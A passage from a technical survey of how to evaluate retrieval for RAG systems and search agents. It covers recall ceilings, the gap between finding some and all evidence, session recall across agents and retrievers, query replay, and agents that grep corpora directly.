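A manual review found errors in 11.5% of the cross-document questions, too few to explain the drop, so the individual pages must be much harder to find. In one example, a question about space missions needed two pages. The retriever found one of them, but returned pages about the wrong missions instead of the other.

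### The ceiling on recall

As the Brooklyn Nets question showed, even a perfect retriever misses evidence when a question has more evidence documents than the list has places. In that case, recall has a ceiling:

maximum recall at *k* = *k* / *m*

QAMPARI has 16.58 evidence documents per question on average, and recall at 10 for a question with that many can't exceed about 60%. The ceiling for the whole benchmark is somewhat higher because many questions have fewer documents than the average. *Beyond Single Embeddings*, by Chen and colleagues, uses only the 531 test questions with five to eight target documents, all of which can reach 100%. If both papers count documents the same way, the other 469 questions average about 28 documents, and the average ceiling over all 1,000 is about 70%.

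This ceiling is one reason recall falls as the number of evidence documents grows. Another is that long lists tend to include obscure items that few passages describe well. An evaluator can separate the ceiling from the retriever's own failures by dividing the number of evidence documents found by the smaller of *k* and *m*. If a question has 20 evidence documents and the retriever fills all ten places with them, it then scores 100% instead of 50%.

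Without this correction, comparisons across question types can mislead. *Lit3R* (Ise, Kumagai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for LitTraceQA, the benchmark on scientific papers described earlier. Its recall at 1 was 84.6% for questions about one paper and 22.2% for questions about several. Most of that gap arises because questions in the second group had three to nine evidence papers, with a median of four, which limits recall at 1 to 25% for a typical question. At *k* = 10, where every question could reach 100%, recall was 100% for the first group and 74.6% for the second, and that gap reflects a real difficulty.

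### Finding some of the evidence and finding all of it

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between finding some evidence and finding all of it. They used the 2,255 answerable questions from MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark built on 609 news articles. Each question has two to four labelled facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 6,296 passages of 256 tokens and ranked them with an OpenAI embedding model.

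| Passages retrieved | At least one labelled fact found | Every labelled fact found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

With ten passages, the retriever found at least one relevant passage for 82% of questions and every relevant passage for 19%. It found every relevant passage for 8% of what the benchmark calls inference questions. Hit at *k* gives full credit for one relevant result, so it would make this retriever look far better than it is.

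The gap that Banerjee and colleagues treat as a structural limit of similarity search is about the size the simple formula predicts. If a retriever finds at least one of two independent facts 82% of the time, it finds each fact 58% of the time and both 33% of the time. With three facts, the same calculation gives 8% for finding all of them. The measured 19% lies between 33% and 8%, so a retriever with a moderate chance of finding each fact would produce this gap without being especially bad at finding combinations.

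The 19% probably also understates fact coverage, because different news articles often report the same event and only the labelled sentence counts in the test.

The team then tested answers on a sample of 50 questions. In one condition, the model received the top passages from the whole corpus. In the other, it received every article that contained a labelled fact, mixed with 20 unrelated articles, about 58,000 tokens in total. Both prompts asked for an answer and the lines that supported it.

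| Model | Top 10 passages | Top 200 passages | All evidence articles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% |

Supplying the evidence raised accuracy by 26 to 34 points compared with supplying the top ten passages. With 50 questions, the standard error of each figure is five to seven points, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. In a second test with three open models and 200 questions, the gaps were 13 to 36 points.

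Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem with the comparison. The retriever had to search 609 articles, while the supplied-evidence condition contained only the right articles and 20 others. The gap therefore partly reflects the difficulty of finding the right articles, and does not show that reading long documents beats retrieval when both start from the same collection. The 50 sampled questions were also easier than the full set. The top ten passages contained every labelled fact for 28% of them, compared with 19% overall.

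A comparison on a second benchmark did use matched collections. Each question concerned one of 11 scientific papers, and the model read either all 11 papers or the three best paragraphs from them. On the 38 answerable questions, reading all 11 papers scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the better of two retrieval setups, on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage is smaller, and a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance with so few questions.

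Answer accuracy can also exceed the share of questions with complete retrieval. With ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of the sampled questions correctly, although at most 28% had complete evidence, so it answered at least 32% correctly without all the labelled evidence. Banerjee and colleagues claim only that coverage limits answers grounded in the evidence, and only if the labels are exhaustive and every labelled fact is necessary.

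The paper's title overstates its results. Even when given every evidence article, GPT-5 cited all the labelled lines for 36% of questions, Gemini for 40% and Claude for 10%. In some of the failures, the models may have cited other sentences with the same meaning, but some are probably reading errors.

### Why some evidence stays hidden

Near-duplicate passages use up places in the results list. Qian and colleagues report that the first 100 results for a QAMPARI question held about 50 relevant passages but only about seven distinct answers. Their language-model checker may have wrongly accepted some of the 50, because a separate count based on matching the answer text gave only 21, but that is still about three passages per answer. A longer list helps only slowly if most of the added passages repeat answers already in it.

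Linked facts cause a different problem because, as with the Belfast passage, the question may not contain the words needed to find them. Banerjee and colleagues hid two sentences in a million characters of book text. One said that a character called Stuart had been vegan for years, and the other that brandade is a dish made with salted cod. The question was "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" It contains the rare word "brandade", which also appears in the sentence about the dish, but nothing in it suggests searching for vegans. In tests of this kind, an embedding model had to return 920 lines, more than a fifth of the text, before the results included both sentences.

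A similar loss happens when a passage no longer identifies the document it came from. In the test with scientific papers, questions referred to a paper by its author or by two or three words from its title, as in "In Smith et al., ...". A paragraph from the middle of the paper rarely repeats the author's name or those title words. The top ten results from the full collection held all the evidence for 48% of questions with these short references, compared with 60% of questions with longer descriptions of the paper's subject.

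The third mechanism is that a single query vector can't be close to several targets that are far apart. If two target passages have vectors at a right angle, the best compromise lies halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. For five targets at right angles to one another, the best equal similarity is 1/√5, or 0.45. An irrelevant passage whose vector lies near the compromise will rank above all of them.

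In *Beyond Single Embeddings*, Chen and colleagues sorted questions into four groups by the average distance between their target passages. All four embedding models did worse as the distance grew, even when the number of targets was the same. The team also built an artificial task in which each query had five widely separated targets. A model that produced one query vector found all five in its top ten at most about 20% of the time, while a model that produced several vectors found all five every time.

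Real questions are less extreme. The target passages for one QAMPARI question had an average similarity of 0.86 to each other and 0.74 to passages for other questions. A question asking for films by one director has target passages that resemble each other, so a single vector can be close to many of them.

Chen and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Weller and colleagues (2025) that, for any fixed vector length, there are combinations of relevant documents that no query vector can retrieve together. If each vector were a single number, for example, a query could only rank the documents from highest to lowest or from lowest to highest, so the top two would always be the two at one end. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and allow far more combinations. The result proves that the limit exists but doesn't establish how often users' questions reach it.

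### Lists

List questions need a retriever with high recall and a generator that can use many passages. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, evaluated the two separately on QAMPARI. Their retriever returned 200 passages per question, which contained 72.5% of the answers. They then had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the passages in three ways.

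| How the model read the passages | Precision of the answers | Recall of the answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 26.6% | 37.8% | 28.1% |
| One passage at a time | 10.2% | 69.5% | 16.3% |
| One at a time, then checking every answer | 31.4% | 60.2% | 36.3% |

When the model read everything together, it output about half the answers the retriever had found. Reading one passage at a time recovered nearly all of them, along with many wrong ones. The checking step turned each condition into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a named person had worked at the Juilliard School, and retrieved another passage to help answer it. This removed most of the wrong answers but also some right ones. The true precision is probably higher than the table shows, because the team traced more than half the errors to faulty reference lists.

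QUEST is harder for retrievers because its questions combine conditions, as in "films about bats that are not Superhero films". An embedding of that question is likely to be close to superhero films about bats, which the question excludes. Its questions have 10.5 answers on average. Qian and colleagues tested three embedding models, which found 21% to 27% of the answers in their first 100 results, and every answer for 3% to 5% of the questions.

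In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested complete agents on 900 questions, many of which ask for a full list. The agents searched the live web, and a language model compared their answers with the reference answers. The results below are from January 2026 and compare the two best agents.

| Result | Gemini Deep Research | GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right answers | 66.1% | 65.2% |
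| All the right answers, plus wrong ones | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Some right answers missing | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| No right answers | 10.0% | 14.1% |
| Average F1 | 81.9% | 79.0% |

Agents often miss answers because they stop searching too early. On a question about airport rankings, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that appeared to contain the data, could not open it and gave up. Gemini found the same data, kept searching other sources and got part of the answer. An agent can't confirm from the web that a list is complete, so it has to judge whether another search is worthwhile.

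Padding is the opposite error, and F1 can reward it. For a list answer, the earlier formula for F1 becomes:

F1 = 2 × correct items / (items submitted + items in the reference)

Adding an item to a list raises the list's expected F1 if the item's probability of being right is more than half the current F1. An agent whose list would score 80% therefore gains by adding any candidate that is more than 40% likely to be right, even if the candidate is probably wrong. If users would act on every item, the evaluator should also report the share of lists that are exactly correct.

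DeepSearchQA scores only the final list, so it can't distinguish an agent that never found a page from one that read the page and left out its contents. CMASS makes this distinction possible for the DeepSearchQA questions it reuses, because its corpus is fixed and labelled.

### Counts and averages

Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, asked for the average number of goals per tournament across 22 football World Cups, each with its own Wikipedia page. Their embedding search returned 40 passages, which covered only 13 tournaments. The model added up the goals correctly for those 13 and answered 133.8, but the correct average was 123.64. Putting as many pages as possible into the prompt covered eight tournaments and gave 119.25.

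Recall is severely limited for such questions. The same team built a corpus of 350 invented hotel pages, and one question is which hotel has the most reviews. Answering it requires checking all 350 pages, but a system that retrieves 40 passages can cover at most 40 hotels, or 11%. Embedding search led to correct answers on 33% of the hotel questions.

Accuracy on the World Cup questions was 68%, but this is weak evidence of how well retrieval worked, because OpenAI's o3 answered 71% correctly with no documents, presumably by remembering the results. On the hotel questions, which it could not have seen before, o3 answered 5% correctly without documents.

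The error in a count is a poor substitute for measuring how much of the evidence a system found. Zhu and colleagues reported both the share of evidence passages found and the average size of the error relative to the true count on AGGBench, their benchmark of counting questions about research papers. All the systems they compared used GPT-4o mini, an older small model.

| System | Evidence found | Average error, relative to the true count |
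|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0% | 177% |
| Plain top-*k* retrieval | 0.8% | 53% |
| HippoRAG, which searches a graph of entities | 9.2% | 46% |
| DFA, Zhu and colleagues' own agent | 21.1% | 86% |

On AGGBench, DFA found the most evidence and plain retrieval found almost none, but plain retrieval had the smaller average count error. An evaluator who saw only the count errors would therefore prefer plain retrieval. The error can't exceed 100% when an answer is too low, but it has no limit when an answer is too high. More than half of the benchmark's 362 questions also have a true count of five or fewer, so a low guess is seldom far off.

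DFA gets its higher recall by filtering passages instead of ranking them. For "How many papers apply to the legal domain?", it keeps every passage that contains words such as "legal" or "law", then loosens or tightens the filter, and can go back if it has removed too much. Filtering has no fixed *k*, so it can return all the evidence, however many passages contain it. With Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, DFA still found only 49% of the evidence.

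### What raises recall

| Method | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Split the question into several queries | Ott and colleagues, page images | Complete recall at 10 rose from 67.2% to 69.2% |
| Search with several query vectors | Chen and colleagues, *Beyond Single Embeddings*, filtered QAMPARI questions | Average relative gain of 21% in MRecall |
| Retrieve, check the results and retrieve again | Qian and colleagues, QAMPARI | MRecall at 100 rose by 3.0 to 4.5 points |
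| Search for papers related to those already found | Ise and colleagues, questions about several papers | Recall at 50 rose from 64.7% to 94.0% |

These gains use different scores and corpora, so their sizes don't rank the methods.

Splitting the question is the simplest method. A language model writes a query for each part, the retriever runs them separately, and the system takes results from each list in turn. Ott and colleagues report results for only one retriever, which had a small average gain. They say splitting can beat reranking when the evidence is in different documents. Splitting doesn't help find a link that the question doesn't mention, because the model has no words for it to put in a query.

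Adding words to a single query is less reliable. In *Beyond Single Embeddings*, having GPT-4.1 mini append keywords raised scores by 3% on ambiguous questions but lowered them by 9% on QAMPARI. Reordering the retrieved documents to favour variety barely changed scores on the ambiguous questions and lowered them by 2% on QAMPARI.

The same study's several-vector model generates vectors one after another, searches with each and merges the result lists. Its average gain on QAMPARI rose to 145% on the third of questions whose targets were least alike. On ambiguous questions, which have fewer targets each, the average gain was 4%. A large percentage gain can reflect a very low starting score, so an evaluator should ask for the scores themselves.

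Retrieve-verify-retrieve, the method of Qian and colleagues, uses what the first search found to look for what it missed. The system works as follows:

1. The retriever returns 100 passages for the question.
2. A language model marks each passage as relevant or not.
3. The system appends the top three to six relevant passages to the question and searches again, using a retriever trained to find relevant passages that differ from the ones it was given.
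4. The final list keeps the passages that passed the check and fills the remaining places, up to 100, from the second search.

The gain depends on the language model's check of the passages, not on returning more text, since the final list is as long as before. Without the check, combining 50 passages from each search scored 28.5% for the best retriever, slightly below the 29.3% from one search. The check raised the score to 33.7%, and a perfect check, which looked for the reference answers, raised it to 36.3%. Only 34% of the passages the language model accepted contained an answer.

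More rounds brought little gain when the language model did the checking, although a perfect check kept improving the results through five rounds. Two rounds took about 8.5 seconds per question with that retriever, compared with 3.75 for one search. On QUEST the method raised MRecall by only about 1.3 points, to 6.0% at best. Two search agents that Qian and colleagues tested as baselines generally found fewer answers than a single search with the same retriever.

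Lit3R's large gain comes from using relations between documents. A question about a line of research may refer to one paper but depend on three others. The system first searches with the whole question and with parts of it, and a language model picks out the papers that contain evidence. For each of those papers, the system finds neighbours in three ways: papers with a similar title and abstract, papers that cite at least two of the same references, and papers that share words with its opening text. Finally, it merges the neighbours with the original ranking.

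The jump from 64.7% to 94.0% was measured on 29 questions from the same set that Ise and colleagues used to choose their settings, so it is probably somewhat too large. The system also did well on the official test, where the papers in its final answers included 98.9% of the evidence papers for 71 new questions, but the test did not measure how much the expansion step contributed. Scientific papers suit the method unusually well because their reference lists show which papers are related. Contracts or meeting notes may have no equivalent.

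For counts and averages, avoiding top-*k* search may work better than improving it. Koshorek and colleagues had a language model turn every document into a row of a table before any questions were asked. For each question, the model then wrote a database query that covered every row. This method answered 90% of the hotel questions correctly when the team chose columns to suit the questions, and 52% when the model chose the columns after seeing a dozen documents and ten sample questions. Embedding search answered 33% correctly.

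The approach assumes that all the documents describe the same kind of thing, such as hotels or tournaments. It also moves the risk of error to the step that fills the table. On a set of company filings, the version with model-chosen columns answered 23% of the aggregate questions correctly, against 60% for embedding search. The model had recorded one company's capital spending as 1, meaning a million, and another's as 1, meaning a billion. Recall at *k* can't detect this kind of error, so evaluators have to check the table's values against the documents.

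## Scoring agents that search many times

When a retriever receives one query and returns one list, any evidence missing from the list is the retriever's failure. The evidence a search agent finds depends on the queries it writes, how well the retriever ranks documents for them, and how long the agent keeps searching. A single recall figure for the whole session combines all three factors, so an evaluator choosing a retriever or an agent needs to measure them separately.

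### One search against twenty-two

Chen and colleagues measured recall on BrowseComp-Plus in two ways. In the one-shot test, they gave the retriever the whole question as its query and checked the ranked list. In the session test, an agent searched with the same retriever and received five documents per search, and they measured the share of evidence documents that appeared in any of its results. The BrowseComp-Plus leaderboard also has separate tables for agents paired with retrievers and for retrievers alone.

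| Who wrote the queries | Searches per question | Evidence found with BM25 | Evidence found with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (whole question, top 5) | 1 | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| Nobody (whole question, top 100) | 1 | 4.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9–10 | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10–11 | 23.0% | 50.8% |
| o3 | 24–26 | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22–23 | 61.7% | 79.0% |

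The gap between 14.5% and 79.0% exaggerates what GPT-5 adds. GPT-5 made about 22 searches with the embedding model and received up to 109 documents, so recall at 100 is the fairer comparison. Searching with the whole question found 47.7% of the evidence in the top 100 results, so GPT-5's own queries added about 31 points. Those queries also found slightly more than the whole question's top 1,000 results, which contained 76.7% of the evidence.

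The one-shot test also exaggerates the difference between retrievers. With 100 results for the whole question, the embedding model found ten times as much evidence as BM25. When GPT-5 wrote the queries, the embedding model found 1.3 times as much. BrowseComp questions are long and avoid naming their subject, which leaves BM25 few useful words to match, but an agent can put names and dates into its queries as it learns them.

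A weak agent can find less evidence than a single search with the unedited question. With the embedding model, Qwen3-32B found 7.8% of the evidence, about half of what the top five results for the question contained. It searched less than once per question on average, but that explains only a small part of the loss. Most of the loss came from its queries, which worked less well than the question itself.

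Search length and query quality are harder to separate, since a model that thinks for longer tends to search more and write better queries. Chen and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort with the embedding model. It made 1.9 searches and found 17.4% of the evidence at the low setting, 13.6 searches and 41.3% at the medium setting, and 23.9 searches and 49.3% at the high setting. Going from medium to high added about ten searches and eight points. With the same retriever, o3 made almost the same number of searches as gpt-oss-20b at the high setting but found 73.2% of the evidence, and that 24-point gap has to come from what the two models searched for.

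Some of an agent's session recall may come from memory. Without searching, o3 answered 19.5% of the questions and GPT-5 answered 26.2%, and Chen and colleagues suspect that both models saw BrowseComp questions in training. A model that already has a guess can search for it by name, and every evidence document it finds that way counts towards its recall, so high session recall doesn't always mean that the agent searched well.

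### Ranked, shown, opened and used

Recall also depends on what counts as finding a document. A retriever may rank an evidence document 40th when the agent receives only the top five results. If the document is in the top five, the agent may get only a short preview and never open the full text. Even if the agent reads the full text, that text may not affect its answer. Chen and colleagues count a document as found once a search has returned it to the agent. CMASS applies the same rule, so a document the agent never opened counts as much as one it read in full.

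BrowseComp-Plus previews are the first 512 tokens of each document. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the average document length as 7,846 tokens, so a preview shows about a fifteenth of an average document. For 13.5% of the questions, no gold document contains the answer in its first 512 tokens, as the section on building a corpus explained. CMASS previews are shorter, at most 500 characters, or about 80 words.

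Agents rarely open full documents, even when they can. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a second tool that returned whole documents. For each question, it made about ten searches, which returned up to 50 results in total, and opened fewer than two documents. Meng and colleagues found that a similar tool could even lower recall. With one retriever, gpt-oss-20b's recall fell from 62.8% to 60.2% because it searched less once it could read more. It still answered more questions correctly, but session recall does not measure how much an agent reads.

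Recall is harder to interpret when agents retrieve passages. Meng and colleagues split the corpus into 2.8 million passages of up to 250 words, but the relevance labels belong to whole documents, so an agent gets full credit for any passage from an evidence document, even one that contains none of the evidence. Passage recall can also be misleadingly low. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, gpt-oss-20b's recall was 47.0% on passages and 57.0% on documents, while its accuracy was almost identical. The recall of a passage retriever isn't comparable with that of a document retriever unless the labels mark where in the document the evidence is.

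Use is the hardest stage to measure. Chen and colleagues asked agents to cite their sources and measured the share of retrieved evidence documents that each agent cited. With the embedding model, GPT-5 cited 77% of the evidence it had retrieved and o3 cited 60%. Citation is only a rough sign of use, because a model can rely on a document without citing it or cite a document to support an answer it already had. Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120b retrieved about the same share of the evidence. Opus 4 cited 72% of what it retrieved and gpt-oss-120b cited 56%, but gpt-oss-120b gave more correct answers.

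To tell these stages apart later, an evaluator has to save enough detail during the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording each query, the index version, the ranked results, and the part of those results that entered the model's context. With that record, an evaluator can check whether the evidence appeared before the decision that needed it, and whether a later query found evidence that an earlier one missed. The logs behind CMASS list the documents without ranks, so Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues could not follow TREC in limiting their pool to the top results of each search.

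The record can also be used to plot fact coverage after each search. Session recall never falls as an agent keeps searching, so two agents can both end at 80% even if one got there after five searches and the other after 50. The plot shows this difference, which matters to a developer who pays for every search.

### Many facts from few documents

The CMASS results show that document recall and fact coverage can differ widely. All three agents searched ClimbMix with BM25. On the 204 HotpotQA questions, GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved 17.2% of the labelled documents but covered 90.2% of the required facts.

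These findings are compatible because each question has about 54 labelled documents, and most of them repeat one another. Suppose a question needs two facts, each stated in 27 labelled documents. An agent that finds five documents for one fact and four for the other has a recall of 9/54, or 17%, but a fact coverage of 100%. Sol could not have reached high recall anyway. It made 6.7 tool calls per question, and each search returned at most five documents. Even if every call had been a search that returned five new labelled documents, it would have found about 33 of the 54. With this much repetition, document recall mostly measures how long an agent kept collecting documents that state the same facts.

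The results are more puzzling for the 68 questions from Total Recall QA (TRQA), which ask for counts and other totals. The weaker models retrieved more of the evidence but gave fewer correct answers.

| Agent | Tool calls per question | Document recall | Fact coverage | Correct with search | Correct closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.6 | 10.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% | 86.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.4 | 17.0% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 50.0% |
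| Qwen 3.5 9B | 19.7 | 18.6% | 85.8% | 57.4% | 39.7% |

The weaker models found more because they kept searching longer. Qwen made more than twice as many calls as Sol, and a larger share of its results were irrelevant. Sol probably stopped sooner because it could answer 87% of these questions without any documents.

Closed-book scores also explain most of the difference in accuracy. Searching raised Qwen's score by about 18 points, Gemma's by 16 and Sol's by 7, so the models that retrieved more gained more. But Sol gained over half of the 13 points it had left to gain, while Qwen and Gemma gained less than a third of theirs. This is surely partly because totals require arithmetic over many values, which a small model can get wrong even when it has all the values.

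The average fact coverage may also overstate how well the weaker models did. For questions that ask for a total, the score that matters is the share with every fact covered, which Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues don't report. An average of 86% could mean that most questions had every fact covered and a few had hardly any, or that nearly every question lacked a fact or two. The differences in coverage on TRQA are also small for 68 questions and one run per agent, so chance could plausibly explain them, though not the gap in accuracy.

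On the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, agents that made more calls did not cover more facts. Sol covered 75.5% of the facts in 21.5 calls. Gemma covered 31.4% in 23.5 calls, and Qwen needed 49.9 calls to cover the same share. These questions require an agent to work out what to search for, and a weak model that repeats poor queries finds little.

### Swapping one part at a time

The most direct way to compare retrievers for an agent is to keep the agent fixed and change only the retriever. Meng and colleagues did this with five retrievers and two open models. The table gives the session recall of gpt-oss-20b. SPLADE-v3 is a keyword method that learns which words to add and how much weight to give each. ColBERTv2 keeps a vector for every word, and the other two neural models keep one vector for each document or passage.

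| Retriever | Recall on whole documents | Recall on passages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, default settings | 36.6% | 61.6% |
| SPLADE-v3 | 62.8% | 54.5% |
| ColBERTv2 | 63.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| RepLLaMA | 51.4% | 44.9% |

BM25 ranks last on whole documents but first on passages, because its default penalty on long documents is too weak for a corpus whose documents average nearly 8,000 tokens. When Meng and colleagues strengthened the penalty and let repeated words count for more, BM25's recall on whole documents rose to 64.7%, the highest in the column. They chose those settings using the test questions, so that figure is somewhat inflated. Settings borrowed from a different document collection still gave 60.1%, so most of the improvement is real.

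This affects the earlier comparison with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues ran BM25 with the same default settings, so some of the 17-point gap between BM25 and the embedding model is probably due to BM25 being badly configured and the embedding model being well configured. CMASS also uses the defaults, but half of ClimbMix's documents have 614 tokens or fewer, so the weak penalty should do less harm there.

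Keyword search does well partly because of how agents write queries. For a question about a football match, the models in Meng and colleagues' tests sent queries such as "90+7" attendance 61700, made up of numbers, names and quoted phrases instead of full sentences. Most neural retrievers learn from questions in ordinary language. To test whether this mismatch affects recall, the team had a language model turn each query into a question, using the agent's latest reasoning as context. The query "61,880" football attendance became "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?" Recall rose from 54.5% to 58.5% for SPLADE-v3 and from 47.0% to 50.7% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but fell from 61.6% to 58.3% for BM25.

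Pi-Serini, a search agent that Hsu, Yang and Lin built in 2026, relies on BM25 alone. According to Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, its result on BrowseComp-Plus shows that well-configured BM25 can support a strong agent if the agent can look deep enough into the ranking. Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* that Pi-Serini saves each ranking and lets the agent page through it, so the agent can still reach a document at rank 40.

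These results are good evidence that keyword search remains a serious option for agents, but they don't show that it is the best in general. They come from one benchmark, and the instructions given to an agent can shape its queries. The CMASS prompt, for example, includes an instruction to prefer short keyword searches over long natural-language ones, so an embedding model tested with that prompt is tested on queries meant for BM25.

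CMASS and the first table in this section do the reverse, keeping the retriever fixed and swapping the agents. A developer can use the results to see which model collects more evidence with that search tool. But models may remember some answers from training, so the results can't show which model is better at searching unless the evaluator also reports closed-book scores or uses questions that none of the models can answer without searching.

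Testing every agent with every retriever shows how much each contributes. Moving from GPT-4.1 with BM25 to GPT-5 with the embedding model raises recall on BrowseComp-Plus from 16.4% to 79.0%, or 62.6 points. The retriever's share of that gain depends on which part changes first. Changing the retriever first adds 20.5 points, and changing the agent then adds 42.1. In the other order, the agent adds 45.3 points and the retriever 17.3. The retriever's effect also depends on the agent, since replacing BM25 with the embedding model added 28 points for Opus 4 and under five for Qwen3-32B, which hardly searched.

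Every cell in such a grid should come from the same setup. When Meng and colleagues repeated Chen and colleagues' test of gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, they got 57.0% recall with 30 searches per question, compared with 49.3% and 24 searches in the original. They attributed the improvement to a newer version of vLLM, the software that ran the model. The difference is larger than the gap between Qwen3-Embedding-8B and SPLADE-v3 in the table above, so copying a baseline from an older paper can reverse a comparison.

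### Replaying saved queries

Swapping retrievers in live runs also changes the queries, because an agent chooses its next search after reading the latest results. It also searches more with a poor retriever. In Meng and colleagues' passage tests, gpt-oss-20b made 31 searches per question with BM25 and 38 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. To compare rankings on identical queries, an evaluator can save the queries from one set of runs and send them all to each retriever. This takes little compute because no language model has to run again.

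Few published tests do exactly this. Meng and colleagues ran all their agents live, but they released the complete traces, so another team could replay the queries. Q2D-Web, a September 2026 benchmark by Schall and colleagues, tests retrievers on queries that agents have reformulated. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues note that it does not measure whether an agent searching step by step ends up with the right answer. *Route Me If You Can* (2026) stores a fixed set of rewrites of each query, along with the lists that BM25, SPLADE and an embedding model return for them. Its rewrites come from query-rewriting methods, not from agents in the middle of a search.

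That difference matters because an agent's later queries depend on earlier results. In the Giles question, suppose an agent using retriever A sends three queries: one for where Billy Giles died, one for the country Belfast is in, and one for the currency of Northern Ireland. Retriever A finds the right passage each time. When the evaluator replays the queries, retriever B misses the passage on Giles's death but finds the other two, for a fact coverage of two out of three. In a live run, an agent using B would not have read the word "Belfast" and might never have written the second query, so B's score includes a passage found with a query that depended on A's success.

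The log can also favour A. An agent keeps rewording a query until it gets something useful, so the last wording is one that worked with A. B might have found the same passage with the first wording, or might need a different wording.

To reduce these problems, the evaluator can collect logs with each retriever, replay every log through all of them, and check whether the order of the retrievers depends on which one produced the log. The evaluator can also report scores for the first query of each session separately, since the agent wrote that query before seeing any results.

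Relevance labels apply to the whole question, but each query is usually meant to find one fact. The query about Northern Ireland's currency should find one of the three facts, so judging its top five results against all three would cap its score at one third. The simplest fix is to merge the results of all the queries for a question and compute fact coverage on the merged set. To identify which queries failed, an evaluator also needs a record of the fact each query was meant to find.

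Replay shows which retriever ranks better for a given set of queries, and a live swap shows which one a particular agent does better with. If the results differ, a developer choosing a retriever for an existing agent should trust the live runs.

### Agents that search the files directly

Some agents search without a retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model search the raw text of a corpus with ordinary command-line tools, mainly grep, which prints every line that contains a given word or pattern. The agent can chain commands to find lines that contain two terms, read the text around a match, and write small scripts. Li and colleagues argue that a retriever is a bottleneck for a capable model because it drops documents outside the top results before the model can reason about them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, replacing the Qwen3-Embedding-8B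 search tool with direct file search raised accuracy from 69% to 80% and cut the cost of the whole evaluation from $1,440 to $1,016.

If this is how agents will search, much of the method in the preceding sections becomes harder to apply, because each command returns matching lines or files instead of a ranked list, and there is no separate retriever to swap. An agent can still rank documents, though, and nDCG applies to that ranking. On ranking benchmarks, Li and colleagues report an average nDCG at 10 of 0.685 for direct search, compared with 0.470 for the best retrieval baseline. Besides accuracy, they use two measures of the whole trace to see how an agent reached its answers. Coverage is the share of gold documents that appeared anywhere in the trace, as a search result or as a file that a command returned. Localization rewards an agent for narrowing down to a small span within each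 gold document. They report that direct search often did better even when the agent with the retriever had seen the gold documents too. By their account, its advantage came mainly from making better use of each document it reached, which a retrieval score would have missed.

The approach slows down as the corpus grows, since every broad search reads the whole collection. Zhuang and colleagues report Li and colleagues' own scaling test on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Doubling the corpus from 100,000 to 200,000 documents raised the average number of tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9, more than doubled the time and cost, and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 questions reached the call limit.

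Zhuang and colleagues tested direct search on up to a million documents. Using it, the small model GPT-5.4 nano correctly answered 71 of 100 questions on the original corpus and 60 on the enlarged one, where 33 questions ran out of time. They ran everything on a laptop, and a faster machine would have let some of those questions finish. But direct search takes longer as the corpus grows, whatever the hardware. ClimbMix holds about 400 billion tokens, or roughly 1.6 terabytes at four bytes each. A disk that reads five gigabytes a second would need over five minutes for one full scan, and a direct-search agent in Zhuang and colleagues' tests ran around 50 to 120 shell commands per question.

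A third result agrees. *SAG2* (2026) compares a BM25-based method with published results on a benchmark of company documents that grows in nine steps. An agent that searched the files directly matched the BM25-based method's answer quality on the smallest corpus, which has 1,144 documents, but was 31.8 points behind on the largest corpus it was tested on.

Direct search is therefore a good choice for a folder of a few thousand contracts, and in that case the evaluator should score the trace. Larger collections need a component that narrows the search, which can again be scored separately. Zhuang and colleagues' system, RISE, copies BM25's top 1,000 documents for each query into a working folder, which the agent searches with command-line tools. With GPT-5.4 mini, RISE matched direct search at 78% accuracy on the original corpus and cost $0.28 a question, compared with $1.10 for direct search.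 A simpler version of RISE reached 81% on a million documents.

Here recall should measure whether the evidence reached the folder. Zhuang and colleagues report the share of gold documents in the folder and the share the agent saw, which were 78.5% and 79.6% for RISE with GPT-5.4 mini. The second figure should not be larger, because an agent can't see a document that never reached its folder, yet it is larger for every model they tested with RISE. The first figure probably counts only the ten previews that each search prints. Recall should also be reported with the size of the folder. Zhuang and colleagues' folders held up to about ten thousand files, a tenth of the original corpus, and a random tenth would contain about 10% of the evidence.

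## Tracing a wrong answer to retrieval or generation

A system can answer wrongly because the generator didn't receive the evidence or because it misused the evidence it had. To tell which happened, an evaluator has to combine retrieval labels with answer scores. The first step is to check whether the text the generator received supports every required fact.

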